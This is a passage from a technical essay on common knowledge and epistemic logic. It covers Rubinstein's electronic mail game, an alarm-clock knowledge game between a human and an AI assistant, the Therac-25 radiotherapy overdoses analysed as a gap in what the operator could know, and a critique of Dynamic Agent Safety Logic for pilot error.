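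Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If every message took exactly d seconds, it would be common knowledge at t + d that R2 had sent this one. The same would be true if both processors could read one exact clock and R2 included the sending time in the message. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have imprecise timing, so strictly speaking, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge in them. This applies even to the father's announcement to the muddy children, because they will not all take in his words at exactly the same instant.

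### The electronic mail game

The generals refuse to take any risk at all, which may seem to be the whole problem. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave two players payoffs instead, so that they can accept a small risk if the reward justifies it. Each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs depend on whether the world is in state a or state b:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
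|---|---|---|
| A, A | M, M | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0, −L | 0, −L |
| B, A | −L, 0 | −L, 0 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | M, M |

The players want to choose A together in state a, which is more likely, and B together in state b. A player who chooses B alone loses L, while choosing A never leads to a loss. Here, L > M > 0.

Only player 1 learns the state. In state b, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small probability e of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and chooses an action.

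If e is 1%, the computers send about 100 messages on average in state b. By then both players know the state, know that they both know it, and so on for many levels. Yet there is only one equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state a, and in that equilibrium both players choose A however many messages they have exchanged. The proof is by induction on the number of messages, starting from zero.

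If player 1's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the state is a, and she chooses A.

If player 2 has received nothing, either the state is a, or it is b and the first message was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the prior probability of state a at 0.51. With e = 0.01, player 2 puts the probability of state a at 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%. Player 1 chooses A in state a, so player 2 also chooses A.

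Now suppose player 1's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message went missing, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that her own message went missing is therefore

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e).

This is always more than one half. If her message did go missing, player 2 has received nothing and chooses A. Even if player 2 would choose B in the other case, player 1 can expect at most

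−L × 1/(2 − e) + M × (1 − e)/(2 − e)

from choosing B. This is negative because L is greater than M. Choosing A is worth 0, so she chooses A.

Player 2 is in the same position if her computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more. Her confirmation was probably lost, in which case player 1 is still waiting for a reply and chooses A. So player 2 also chooses A, and the same calculation applies to every higher number of messages.

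A more reliable channel does not help. When a player receives no confirmation, their own last message is always more likely to have been lost than the confirmation, because the confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. The probability that the message was lost is about 50.25% when e is 1%, and it falls towards 50% as e approaches zero but never reaches it.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity. Choosing B together is an equilibrium if state b is common knowledge, but not with any finite number of layers. The discontinuity depends on the kind of game. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) compares information structures by their effect on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By that measure, the structures in Rubinstein's game converge to common knowledge as e approaches zero.

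*Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) points out one exception to the result, a second equilibrium in which both players choose B in every state. This equilibrium disappears if choosing B together in state a brings a loss instead of a payoff of 0. Otherwise the result is fairly robust. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and it may fail even when the players decide for themselves whether to communicate.

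Removing the confirmations, however, makes coordination possible. Let M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.01, and suppose that player 1's computer sends a single message in state b and nobody confirms it. If player 2 chooses B whenever the message arrives, then choosing B in state b gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, so she chooses B. When player 2 receives the message, she knows that player 1 is choosing B, so she chooses B too. This is an equilibrium, and the players coordinate 99% of the time in state b.

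The confirmations destroy it because they give player 1 too much information. Without them, she faces a 1% risk in every case, whereas with them she usually learns that her message arrived, but when no confirmation comes, the risk is just over 50% and she would choose A. This makes player 2 nervous when her own confirmation goes unanswered, and the chain of reasoning begins. Both players would do better if they could commit in advance to ignoring the confirmations.

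### The alarm clock

*Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes a game in which the agents send no messages. An alarm clock has a reset button, which always turns the alarm off, and a toggle button, which switches it between on and off. The clock has no indicator, and its owner may have pressed a button in her sleep, so when she wakes up she does not know whether the alarm is on. Her AI assistant can read the alarm's state from the clock's memory but cannot detect which button she presses. To estimate her mood, it tries to determine whether she turned the alarm off knowingly.

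One press after waking up, there are four possible worlds, each consisting of the state in which she found the alarm and the button she pressed:

| World | Alarm now | Left open by the human's information | Left open by the AI's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, reset | off | this world and (on, reset) | only this world |
| on, reset | off | this world and (off, reset) | this world and (on, toggle) |
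| on, toggle | off | this world and (off, toggle) | this world and (on, reset) |
| off, toggle | on | this world and (on, toggle) | only this world |

Suppose the alarm was off and she pressed reset. She knows the alarm is off now, since reset always turns it off. The AI knows this too, and it knows she pressed reset, because toggle would have turned the alarm on. It therefore knows that she knows the alarm is off. But she does not know that the AI knows this about her, because as far as she can tell, the alarm may have been on before she pressed reset. In that case the AI would have registered a change from on to off, which either button could have caused, and it could not have told whether she knew the result.

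If the alarm was on, there is one fewer layer. Both know that the alarm is off, but the AI does not know that she knows.

After she presses reset a second time, the AI knows that she knows the alarm is off, whether or not it was on when she woke up. The alarm was off before this press and is still off, and only reset could have left it off. She can work this out, so she also knows that the AI knows that she knows. But if the alarm was on when she woke up, the AI still cannot tell whether her first press was reset or toggle. If it had been toggle, she would not have known whether the alarm was on before her second press. She would then have considered it possible that the second press had turned the alarm off, in which case the AI could not have identified the button. So the AI does not know that she knows that it knows that she knows.

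The reachability test for common knowledge makes this easier to follow. Write "off RR" for the world in which the alarm was off and she pressed reset twice, with T for toggle. Each link in this chain joins two worlds that the named agent cannot tell apart:

off RR –human– on RR –AI– on TR –human– off TR –AI– off TT –human– on TT

The alarm is now off in the first five worlds and on in the last, which is five steps from off RR. After one reset, the world where the alarm is on was only three steps away. A fact holds at k layers of "everyone knows" if it is true in every world within k steps, so "the alarm is off" holds at two layers after one reset and at four after two.

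Each further reset adds two steps to the chain. To get from a world where the last press was reset to one where the alarm is on, the chain must at some point move to a world where the last press was toggle. Only the AI can confuse the two buttons, and only if the alarm was on before the press. The chain must therefore first reach a world where the alarm was on before the press, which takes as many steps as the whole previous chain. Swapping reset for toggle takes one more step and leads to a world where the alarm is off, so reaching a world where it is on takes at least one step after that. One is enough, because the human cannot tell apart the last two worlds of the previous chain, and she still cannot after toggle is pressed in both.

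The chain therefore gets longer with every press but always ends in a world where the alarm is on, so it never becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off, however often she presses reset. Farestam and Gurov state that n presses give exactly 2n layers, whatever the alarm's initial state. This is right if the alarm was off when she woke up, but if it was on, the number is 2n − 1. The error does not affect the main result.

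Their interpretation of it is less secure. They ask whether the AI can always know what the human knows, and answer with "a resounding 'No'". That is true of her complete state of knowledge, with all its layers. But the AI's task was to find out whether she knows that the alarm is off, and after two consecutive resets it always knows that she does. They also suggest that five presses could trick an AI that reasons only ten layers deep, but it would be mistaken only if it treated ten layers as proof of all the others.

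The game also depends on the clock being badly designed. If the clock had an indicator light that the human was sure to see, and the AI knew she saw it, one press would make it common knowledge that the alarm is off. The AI would still not know which button she had pressed. If the AI could read a record of button presses, pressing the reset button would make it common knowledge that the alarm is off, even without a light.

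### Substitutes for common knowledge

According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, coordinated attack is impossible because the task requires common knowledge and the channel cannot produce it. A designer can therefore change either the channel or the task, and changing the task is often easier.

Many tasks need only a few layers. An alert works if the pilot knows its content, which is one layer. Halpern and Moses mention a sender that keeps a copy of each data packet until the receiver acknowledges it. The sender can safely delete the copy once it knows that the receiver has the packet, and one acknowledgement is enough for that.

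Other tasks allow some time between the two agents' actions. For these, Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge. In one, all agents come to know, within a window of fixed length, both the fact and that it has this same status. In another, they come to know this eventually, with no limit on the time. For the fact that a sender has sent a particular message, which the receiver could not have predicted, their theorems give these results:

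| Channel | Common knowledge | Within a fixed window | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages may never arrive | no | no | no |
| Every message arrives, but the delay has no upper limit | no | no | yes |
| Every message arrives within a known time, but the exact delay is uncertain | no | yes | yes |
| The same, with the sending time in each message and one exact clock for everyone | yes | yes | yes |

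A time window solves uncertain delay but not lost messages, and it leaves an interval in which the agents disagree. Halpern and Moses compare this to a distributed database, whose sites record a transaction at slightly different moments and are briefly inconsistent. Similarly, a cockpit display that shows a new mode half a second after the computer switches to it is wrong for that half second. One remedy is for the computer to announce the switch in advance, along with the time it will take effect. If the two clocks differ by a small known amount, both sides can allow for the difference when choosing the time.

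If messages can be lost, the agents have to rely on probability instead of certainty. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with a probability threshold, such as 90%. A fact is common belief at that threshold if some event has occurred and, whenever that event occurs, every agent assigns a probability of at least 90% to the event itself and at least 90% to the fact. With a threshold of 100%, this is essentially ordinary common knowledge.

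In the version of Rubinstein's game without confirmations, the arrival of the message is an event of this kind. When it arrives, player 2 is certain of it and player 1 gives it a probability of 99%, so state b is common belief at a threshold of 99%. Choosing B is worth the risk to a player who believes there is a probability of more than L/(L + M) that the other will choose B. With L = 2 and M = 1, this is two thirds, well below 99%.

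With automatic confirmations, state b is not common belief even at a threshold of 50%. Any event that could establish common belief would have a minimum number of messages. At that minimum, the player whose latest message has gone unanswered thinks it more likely than not that the exchange stopped one message earlier, so she gives the event a probability below one half. One message without a reply therefore brings the players much closer to common knowledge than a hundred messages with replies, and a designer cannot measure that closeness by counting layers of knowledge.

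An event can also fail to be common belief even when every statement of the form "she believes that he believes that she believes" separately reaches the threshold. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) proves that for any threshold above one half and below 100%, some events almost always meet this condition but are never common belief, even at a lower threshold above one half.

### Links between operators and machines

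How much these theorems matter in a control room depends on whether their assumptions hold there. Rubinstein's result assumes that a player who chooses A is safe, while one who chooses B alone loses L. But when a pilot and a flight computer share an objective, failing to coordinate is equally bad for both. If both players in Rubinstein's game lost L whenever their choices differed, choosing A would no longer protect player 1. Suppose M = 1, L = 2 and e = 0.01, and player 2 chooses B whenever the message has arrived. If player 1 has received no confirmation, choosing B is worth about −0.5 to her and choosing A about −1, so she chooses B. Coordination is then an equilibrium even with the confirmations. Always choosing A is also an equilibrium, so the designers would have to settle on the better one in advance.

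An engineer can also physically prevent either side from starting a machine alone, by having a single controller start it only after receiving both the operator's command and the machine's own safety signal. A missing message then only delays the start. This design doesn't guarantee that the machine will start, but that is usually the right guarantee to give up.

Operators and machines also share more than the two generals do. Clark and Marshall (1981), cited by Halpern and Moses, describe two ways people gain common knowledge. They can belong to the same community, like drivers who all know what a red traffic light means, or they can be present together when something happens. Training gives a crew the first kind of common knowledge, and a horn in a control room comes close to giving it the second. The strict theorem about timing still applies in both cases, but Halpern and Moses argue that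 agents can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict that assumption.

The players in these models can also reason through any number of steps. A pilot who has exchanged four confirmations with a controller is unlikely to reason back to what would have happened if they had exchanged none, and may coordinate successfully for that reason. Experiments are needed to test whether people behave differently when they have common knowledge than when they have only one or two layers of knowledge about what others know.

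Real links can also be worse than the modelled ones. In the cooling-pump example, the warning light always worked, but the machine still could not detect whether the operator had seen it. For nested knowledge, the channel includes the operator's attention as well as the light. Like Cluedo players, the agents in these models also have common knowledge of the model itself, including which messages exist, what each one means and how often they go missing. An operator who does not know that a display can omit a change she has made lacks even the first layer of knowledge, and more confirmations of the same display will not give it to her.

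## The Therac-25 overdoses as a gap in what the operator could know

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. When an operator corrected a treatment on the screen, the machine could fail to adopt the correction, and nothing on the screen showed that it had failed. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses.

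In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They trace two of the six, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, to operator edits that the machine did not register. A different programming error explains the last accident, and the causes of the other three remain uncertain. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) used the unregistered edits to test a formal account of operator knowledge. With their model, one can ask whether any operator, however well trained, could have known from the machine's screen that something was wrong.

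### The edits in Tyler

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the beam. A turntable rotated a target and the filter into the beam for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons.

On 21 March 1986, the operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray by mistake instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again with the same message. The prescribed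 dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how fast she edited. According to Leveson and Turner, the machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets but checked for edits only during the first part of that time. If the operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, one part of the software could miss the change and keep the beam settings for X-rays, while another part registered it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient then received a high-current beam with no filter in its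 path.

### From the display to a conclusion

Moses and Shamo build their model from runs and local states. Its three agents are the operator, the machine and the environment, which covers everything else that is relevant. They leave the environment out of the Therac-25 case because it plays no essential part there.

The operator's local state contains two items from the screen, the state of data entry (no data, original data or modified data) and the machine's displayed status (not ready, ready or treating). The machine's local state records whether it has treatment data, whether the data have been changed and what it is doing.

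Possible-worlds knowledge would make the operator logically omniscient. Moses and Shamo therefore add a second notion, bounded knowledge, which they build up in three tiers:

- **Explicit knowledge** is what the display states, such as "modified data entry is complete" and "device is ready to treat".
- **Automatic knowledge** adds what a competent operator sees at once, such as which of two numbers is larger. In the Therac-25 model, it includes "data is entered accurately".
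- **Deductions** come from a fixed list of rules that she has learned. One rule is that if data entry is complete, the data are correct and the device is ready, treatment can begin.

Let f(l) be the explicit knowledge that local state l gives her. The function a adds the automatic knowledge, and d applies each rule once. Her bounded knowledge is then

d(a(f(l))).

The operator cannot use a conclusion from the third tier as a premise for another deduction. Moses and Shamo chose this limit because people who control a machine have little time for long chains of reasoning. They write K̂ φ for "the operator boundedly knows φ", which means only that φ is on the list of things she concludes. The modeller writes the rules that produce this list, and some of its entries may be false.

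### Sound and adequate knowledge

Moses and Shamo set two standards for this list. The operator's knowledge is sound if it meets two conditions:

1. Everything in her explicit and automatic knowledge is true at every point where she has it.
2. For every rule on her list, the conclusion is true at every point where the premises are true.

A faulty warning light violates the first condition. A driver whose brake-fluid light has failed sees that it is off and concludes that there is enough fluid, although the level may be critically low. A mistaken rule violates the second condition even if every display works.

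The operator's knowledge is adequate if it is sound and she also recognises every unacceptable state. If "bad" stands for "the current state of the system is not acceptable", then K̂ bad must be true whenever bad is. Moses and Shamo imagine an aircraft designer who saves money by fitting a single "wheels up" indicator. When the indicator is off, the wheels may be locked for landing or still moving. The indicator gives the pilot no false information, but she cannot tell whether it is safe to land, so her knowledge is inadequate.

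Adequacy has to include soundness, because an operator who always concluded that something was wrong would never treat a patient, even though she would catch every bad state.

### Why better reasoning cannot help

The main theorem is that if the system is sound, the operator's bounded knowledge is also knowledge in the ordinary possible-worlds sense.

To prove it, suppose she boundedly knows φ at some point, and take any other point where she has the same local state. Her conclusions depend only on her local state, so she has the same explicit and automatic knowledge at both points. By the first condition, all of that knowledge is true at the second point, so if it includes φ, φ is true there. Otherwise φ comes from one of her rules, whose premises are true at the second point, so φ is true there by the second condition. Therefore φ is true at every point she cannot distinguish from the actual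 one, which is the definition of possible-worlds knowledge.

The converse does not hold, because a fact may follow from the display even when the operator has no rule that leads to it. Possible-worlds knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what she can soundly conclude. Logical omniscience makes it a poor description of a person, but the limit is still useful because no human operator could learn something from the display that a perfect reasoner could not.

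Designers can test for this gap by looking for two points that can occur in the system where the operator has the same local state but only one point is bad. If such a pair exists, a perfect reasoner at the bad point does not know that it is bad, and by the theorem no sound list of rules lets the operator conclude it. More rounds of deduction would not help, because each rule in the list only leads from facts that hold at both points to other facts that hold at both. Tests for mode confusion search for a related mismatch.

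If no such pair exists, the interface passes, but it may still be hard to use. Designers could in principle list every local state and mark the bad ones. An operator could memorise that list for a screen with two items, but not for a cockpit with hundreds of indicators.

### The missed edit and the processed edit

In the Therac-25 model, a state is bad when the machine is treating a patient without having processed the modified data. Moses and Shamo compare two runs. In the first, the operator enters the data and then edits them while the machine is still processing the original version. The machine signals that it is ready, she starts the treatment, and the machine uses the original data. In the second, the machine processes the original data, the operator edits them, and the machine processes the new version before she starts the treatment.

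Once treatment is under way, the operator has the same local state in both runs, in which modified data has been entered and the machine is treating. Yet only the first run is in a bad state. The design therefore fails the test, and no set of rules can make the operator's knowledge adequate.

The same problem arises just before she starts the treatment. The display shows "ready" in both runs, but the machine is ready to deliver the edited treatment only in the second. If she accepts the message, her knowledge is unsound, because in the first run she falsely concludes that the machine is ready. She can avoid that conclusion by learning to distrust the message, but she still cannot recognise the bad run.

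The word "verified" on the real screen meant that the settings made by hand in the treatment room, such as the field size, matched the values typed at the console. They could match even when the beam settings were wrong, so the word did not help her.

The January 1987 accident in Yakima, Washington, also fits the test. During setup, the software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The screen showed "beam ready", as it would have if the operator had pressed the button a moment later. Afterwards, AECL told users to look at the turntable before turning on the beam, which gave operators different local states in the two cases. This precaution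 would presumably have been useless in Tyler, because the turntable there had moved to match the edit.

The conclusion that no training could have helped depends on what the model includes in the operator's local state. Moses and Shamo include only the current screen. In Tyler, however, whether the machine missed an edit depended on timing. If the operator's local state also included how long her edit had taken, it would have differed between a fast edit and a slow one. To use that difference, she would have needed to know about the eight seconds, and even AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that he had to edit quickly. Counting seconds would also have been a poor safeguard, but the impossibility result applies to the real machine only if the operator goes by the screen alone.

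Training can also change which runs occur. On 15 April 1986, AECL sent users a letter telling them to disable the cursor-up key with electrical tape and to retype the whole prescription after any mistake. The display stayed the same, but operators could no longer make the kind of edit that the machine had failed to register in Tyler. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. An operator who followed it would have avoided the fault without knowing why, and might have seen little harm in removing the tape.

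### Repairing the display, the software or the beam

Moses and Shamo suggest a fix that would give the operator different local states in the two runs. An edit would turn the ready indicator red and block further action until the machine had processed the new data. The screen would show a data-ready signal only after that.

They argue informally that this works. If the signal appears only when the machine has processed the latest data, then the data have been processed whenever the operator sees the signal. She therefore knows in the possible-worlds sense that the machine is ready, and one simple rule also gives her bounded knowledge of this. Blocking treatment also ensures adequacy, because the bad state can no longer occur. If the designers changed only the indicator, she could still start a bad treatment by mistake, and the screen would then have to keep showing during the treatment that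 the data were unprocessed.

A truthful signal needs a reliable source, though. In Tyler, the part of the software that set the beam had not registered the edit, so if the new signal had depended on that part alone, it would have appeared in the bad run too. But one part of the software held the mode that the operator had typed, and another held the beam settings in use. If we model these two parts as agents, they had distributed knowledge of the mismatch. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that compared the mode with the settings.

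AECL's software correction gave the machine better information about the operator. It added a variable that shows when the cursor is away from the bottom line, so the machine treats the prescription as unfinished while she is still editing. If this works, the runs in which the "beam ready" message was false no longer occur, so the operator knows more from the same screen.

Warning the operator after the bad treatment had begun would have been too late, because the patient had already received the overdose by the time the machine's interlock stopped the beam, after about 0.3 seconds. Adequacy, as Moses and Shamo apply it here, requires the operator to recognise a state in which the machine is already treating. In practice, the ready message is more important because she reads it before she acts.

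An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error, but independent circuits kept its beam off. At the University of Chicago, the error's only symptoms were blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students practised on the Therac-20. AECL's final plan for the Therac-25 added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position.

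Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the accidents. They put more weight on the missing hardware safeguards, the poor software engineering and the manufacturer's failure to follow up early reports. They also argue that operators cannot be responsible for checking software unless they have some way to detect its errors. Moses and Shamo's test shows where operators have no such way, but not whether a better display is the best remedy. A circuit that prevents the overdose is clearly better than a screen that reports it, because the beam can injure someone in a third of a second.

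### What the model assumes

Moses and Shamo assume that the operator reads the display perfectly and draws all her conclusions instantly, though they acknowledge that even simple inferences take time. They also treat "data is entered accurately" as something she knows automatically, although both Tyler accidents began with a typing error that she noticed only after entering the data.

The real screen did give the operator new information after the beam fired. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low, but the hospital's documents explained it only as a "dose input 2" error. The dose reading of 6 units suggested an underdose, but it was wrong because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that another clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some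 days. She also cites an operator who testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

Before the first beam, then, the operator could not have learned from the current screen that anything was wrong. Before the second, she needed only one more rule, never to proceed after Malfunction 54, and she could have followed it without knowing whether the dose was too high or too low. Bounded knowledge can express this difference between missing information and a missing rule. Better training could have supplied the rule and might have prevented the second exposure in March.

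The test is harder to apply before an accident. Moses and Shamo point out that investigators had already identified the faults in their example. Their model includes the missed edit because it was known by then. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors, and it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. A model based on that analysis would probably have omitted the bad run, and the interface would then have passed the test.

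If the model included every conceivable fault, almost every interface would fail the test, because any indicator might fail unnoticed, like the pump display that could freeze. Moses and Shamo avoid this by assuming that the device otherwise works as designed. Their model has no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a fault that occurs once a week from one that occurs once in a million years. Engineers have to decide beforehand which faults are likely or harmful enough to include.

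The model also has only one human agent, although the patient had information that the operator lacked. During the March overdose, the patient felt heat and what seemed like an electric shock, but the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. The operator pressed the key to proceed while he was getting up to find help. During the April overdose, the intercom worked, and the operator heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She went into the treatment room instead of restarting the beam.

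Moses and Shamo's logical language can express what one agent knows about another's knowledge, but they do not use this in their Therac-25 analysis. They planned to extend the method to flight decks, teams of people and drones, and search-and-rescue robots, where information often has to pass between several agents before anyone can act on it. They also wanted to separate knowledge from belief more carefully, so that a model could represent an operator who is confident but wrong.

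## A logic of what pilots know, believe and take to be safe

Suppose a flight computer has left its protected mode, which prevents stalls, and the pilot has not noticed. She pulls the nose up because she believes the protection is still on. A logic of knowledge alone cannot describe her mistake, because nobody can know something false. The master's thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* therefore combined logics of knowledge, belief and safe action into Agent Safety Logic, which Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe later applied to several crashes. Agent Safety Logic is static, meaning it describes a single moment and has no rule for how an event changes what the pilot knows. Ahrenbach added such a rule in Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL), which underlies his argument that a crew and its computer play a knowledge game.

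### Possible actions and safe actions

DASL has the usual operators K and B, and two further operators for every action a. The formula [a]φ means that φ is true after the agent does a, and [a, S]φ means that φ is true after she does a safely. Each has a counterpart in angle brackets. ⟨a⟩φ means that a can occur and φ is true afterwards, and ⟨a, S⟩φ means that a can occur safely and φ is true afterwards. (Ahrenbach's notation also names the agent and the event model.)

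A model has two accessibility relations for each agent, one for knowledge and one for belief. Every action a has a precondition, pre(a), and a safety precondition, preₛ(a). For example, pulling up might be possible whenever the controls work, but safe only in the protected mode.

When an agent acts, product update computes the new knowledge links from the old knowledge links and the new belief links from the old belief links. Unlike a message, an action can also change basic facts. Ahrenbach's definition of these changes is circular because it takes a fact's new value from the updated model, which depends on that value. A modeller therefore has to list the changes separately.

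### The axioms

In this table, a knowledge link is a pair of worlds in the knowledge relation, and a belief link is a pair in the belief relation.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kφ → φ | What she knows is true | Every world has a knowledge link to itself |
| D, 4 and 5 for belief | Bφ → ¬B¬φ; Bφ → BBφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Her beliefs are consistent, and she is right about what she believes | Those given earlier for D, 4 and 5 |
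| EP1 | Kφ → Bφ | She believes what she knows | Every belief link is also a knowledge link |
| EP2 | Bφ → BKφ | She believes that she knows what she believes | A belief link followed by a knowledge link amounts to a belief link |
| EP3 | Bφ → KBφ | She knows what she believes | A knowledge link followed by a belief link amounts to a belief link |
| SP | [a]φ → [a, S]φ | Whatever follows from an action follows from doing it safely | Every safe performance of a is a performance of a |
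| PR | ⟨a⟩φ → B⟨a, S⟩φ | She acts only if she believes the action is safe | See below |

Knowledge here satisfies neither introspection axiom. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) lists the axioms of the slightly different static logic, which include positive introspection for knowledge but not EP3.

Ahrenbach presents DASL as a more realistic account of human reasoning, and it is more realistic in leaving out negative introspection. But the pilot is still logically omniscient, because DASL keeps the rule that she knows and believes every theorem. She can be wrong about the mode, but she always works out what follows from her beliefs, whereas Moses and Shamo's operator can fail to do so.

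### A pilot who is wrong about the mode

A model with two worlds is enough to represent the pilot's mistake. Ahrenbach's paper does not contain this model, but we can check it against his axioms. Let p be "the protected mode is on". The proposition p is true in the world *on* and false in *off*, the actual world.

| World | Knowledge links lead to | Belief links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| off (actual) | off, on | on |
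| on | on | on |

At *off*, the pilot believes p, since p is true in the only world compatible with her beliefs. She does not know p, because her knowledge links also lead to *off*, where p is false. She does not know that p is false either. She believes that she knows p, because she does know it at *on*.

The axioms for knowledge and belief all hold:

- T holds because each world has a knowledge link to itself.
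- D, 4 and 5 hold for belief because each world has exactly one belief link, and it leads to *on*.
- EP1 holds because both belief links are also knowledge links.
- EP2 holds because a belief link leads to *on*, and the only knowledge link from there stays at *on*.
- EP3 holds because, wherever a knowledge link leads, the belief link after it leads to *on*, as it would have from the start.

Negative introspection fails at *off*. The pilot does not know p there, and she does not know that she doesn't know it, because her information is consistent with *on*, where she would know p. The model has no knowledge link from *on* back to *off*, and Hintikka also allowed such one-way links.

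In a model built from runs and local states, links between worlds always go both ways. If the cockpit display looks the same in both modes, each world is accessible from the other, as with the pump display that could freeze. DASL allows one-way links, so it can describe a pilot who overlooks the chance that the display is wrong. The modeller has to decide which possibilities the pilot overlooks, because the links cannot be derived from the display.

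### Why negative introspection has to go

DASL contains EP1, EP2 and D. As the earlier discussion of Voorbraak's result explained, adding axiom 5 for knowledge to these three makes belief imply knowledge. In symbols, the proof has four steps:

1. Bp → BKp, by EP2.
2. BKp → ¬B¬Kp, by D.
3. ¬B¬Kp → ¬K¬Kp, by EP1.
4. ¬K¬Kp → Kp, by axiom 5.

So Bp implies Kp, and by T, Kp implies p. No pilot could then have a false belief, so the logic could not describe the mistakes it was designed to model.

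The two-world model shows the same thing. To satisfy axiom 5, we would have to add the missing knowledge link from *on* to *off*. The belief link from *off* to *on*, followed by this new link, leads back to *off*, so EP2 requires a belief link from *off* to itself. The pilot's beliefs then no longer rule out the actual world, where p is false, so she no longer believes p.

Alves and colleagues also derive the collapse, and blame it on EP2. They suggest a weaker version of axiom 5 that requires negative introspection only for true propositions:

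p → (¬Kp → K¬Kp).

They did not work out the effects of the weaker axiom, but these follow easily from the proof above. If the pilot believes p, the first three steps give ¬K¬Kp. If p is also true, the weaker axiom then gives Kp. Every true belief would therefore count as knowledge, even a lucky guess about the mode. False beliefs would still be possible, since the weaker axiom requires nothing of false propositions and the two-world model satisfies it.

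The first three steps do not use axiom 5, so they hold in DASL as it stands. A pilot who believes p does not know that she doesn't know p. The converse is also true in DASL, although Ahrenbach does not state it. Suppose the pilot does not believe p. By axiom 5 for belief, she believes that she doesn't believe it, and by EP3 she knows that she has this belief. Axioms D and 4 guarantee that such a belief about her own beliefs is correct, and she knows this too, so she knows that she doesn't believe p. By EP1, anyone who doesn't believe p doesn't know it. She therefore knows that she doesn't know p. Together, the two directions give

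Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp.

In DASL, a pilot lacks negative introspection about p exactly when she believes p without knowing it. If p is false, this means she has a false belief. The equivalence depends on EP3, so it does not hold in the static logic, where a false belief still implies a lack of negative introspection but the converse can fail.

### Acting only on what seems safe

PR, the rationality axiom, connects beliefs with actions. Ahrenbach uses it to infer what a pilot must have been unaware of when she did something unsafe. All of his accident proofs have the same form. Suppose a pilot does a when preₛ(a) is false:

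1. She believes preₛ(a), by PR.
2. She does not know preₛ(a), by T, since it is false.
3. She does not know that she doesn't know it, because she believes it.

The first step uses PR with the trivial outcome "true", ⟨a⟩true → B⟨a, S⟩true. But Ahrenbach states the axiom for every outcome φ, which is far too strong. If a pilot pulls up and the aircraft stalls, and φ is "the aircraft is stalling", PR implies she believed both that she could pull up safely and that the aircraft would be stalling afterwards.

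In the two-world model, the stronger version leads to a contradiction. Pulling up is safe only in the protected mode and does not change the mode. The mode is actually off, so it stays off when she pulls up. By PR, she must have believed that she could pull up safely and that the mode would be off afterwards. No world fits both beliefs, because the mode would have to be on before she pulled up and off afterwards. Her beliefs would therefore be inconsistent, which D forbids. The same argument applies to any action that leaves its own safety precondition unchanged. The full axiom therefore implies that nobody ever performs such an action unsafely, which rules out the accidents it is supposed to explain.

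The version with the trivial outcome avoids this problem. It holds in the two-world model because pulling up is safe in the one world the pilot takes seriously, and it is sufficient for the accident proofs.

Ahrenbach's soundness proof for DASL does not reveal the problem because one step has an implication backwards. His condition for PR says that every outcome of doing the action safely in a world the pilot believes possible is also an outcome of doing it in the actual world. The axiom needs the converse. If a pilot is certain that an action cannot be done safely, the condition holds trivially because there are no safe outcomes to check, so it does not rule out her doing the action anyway.

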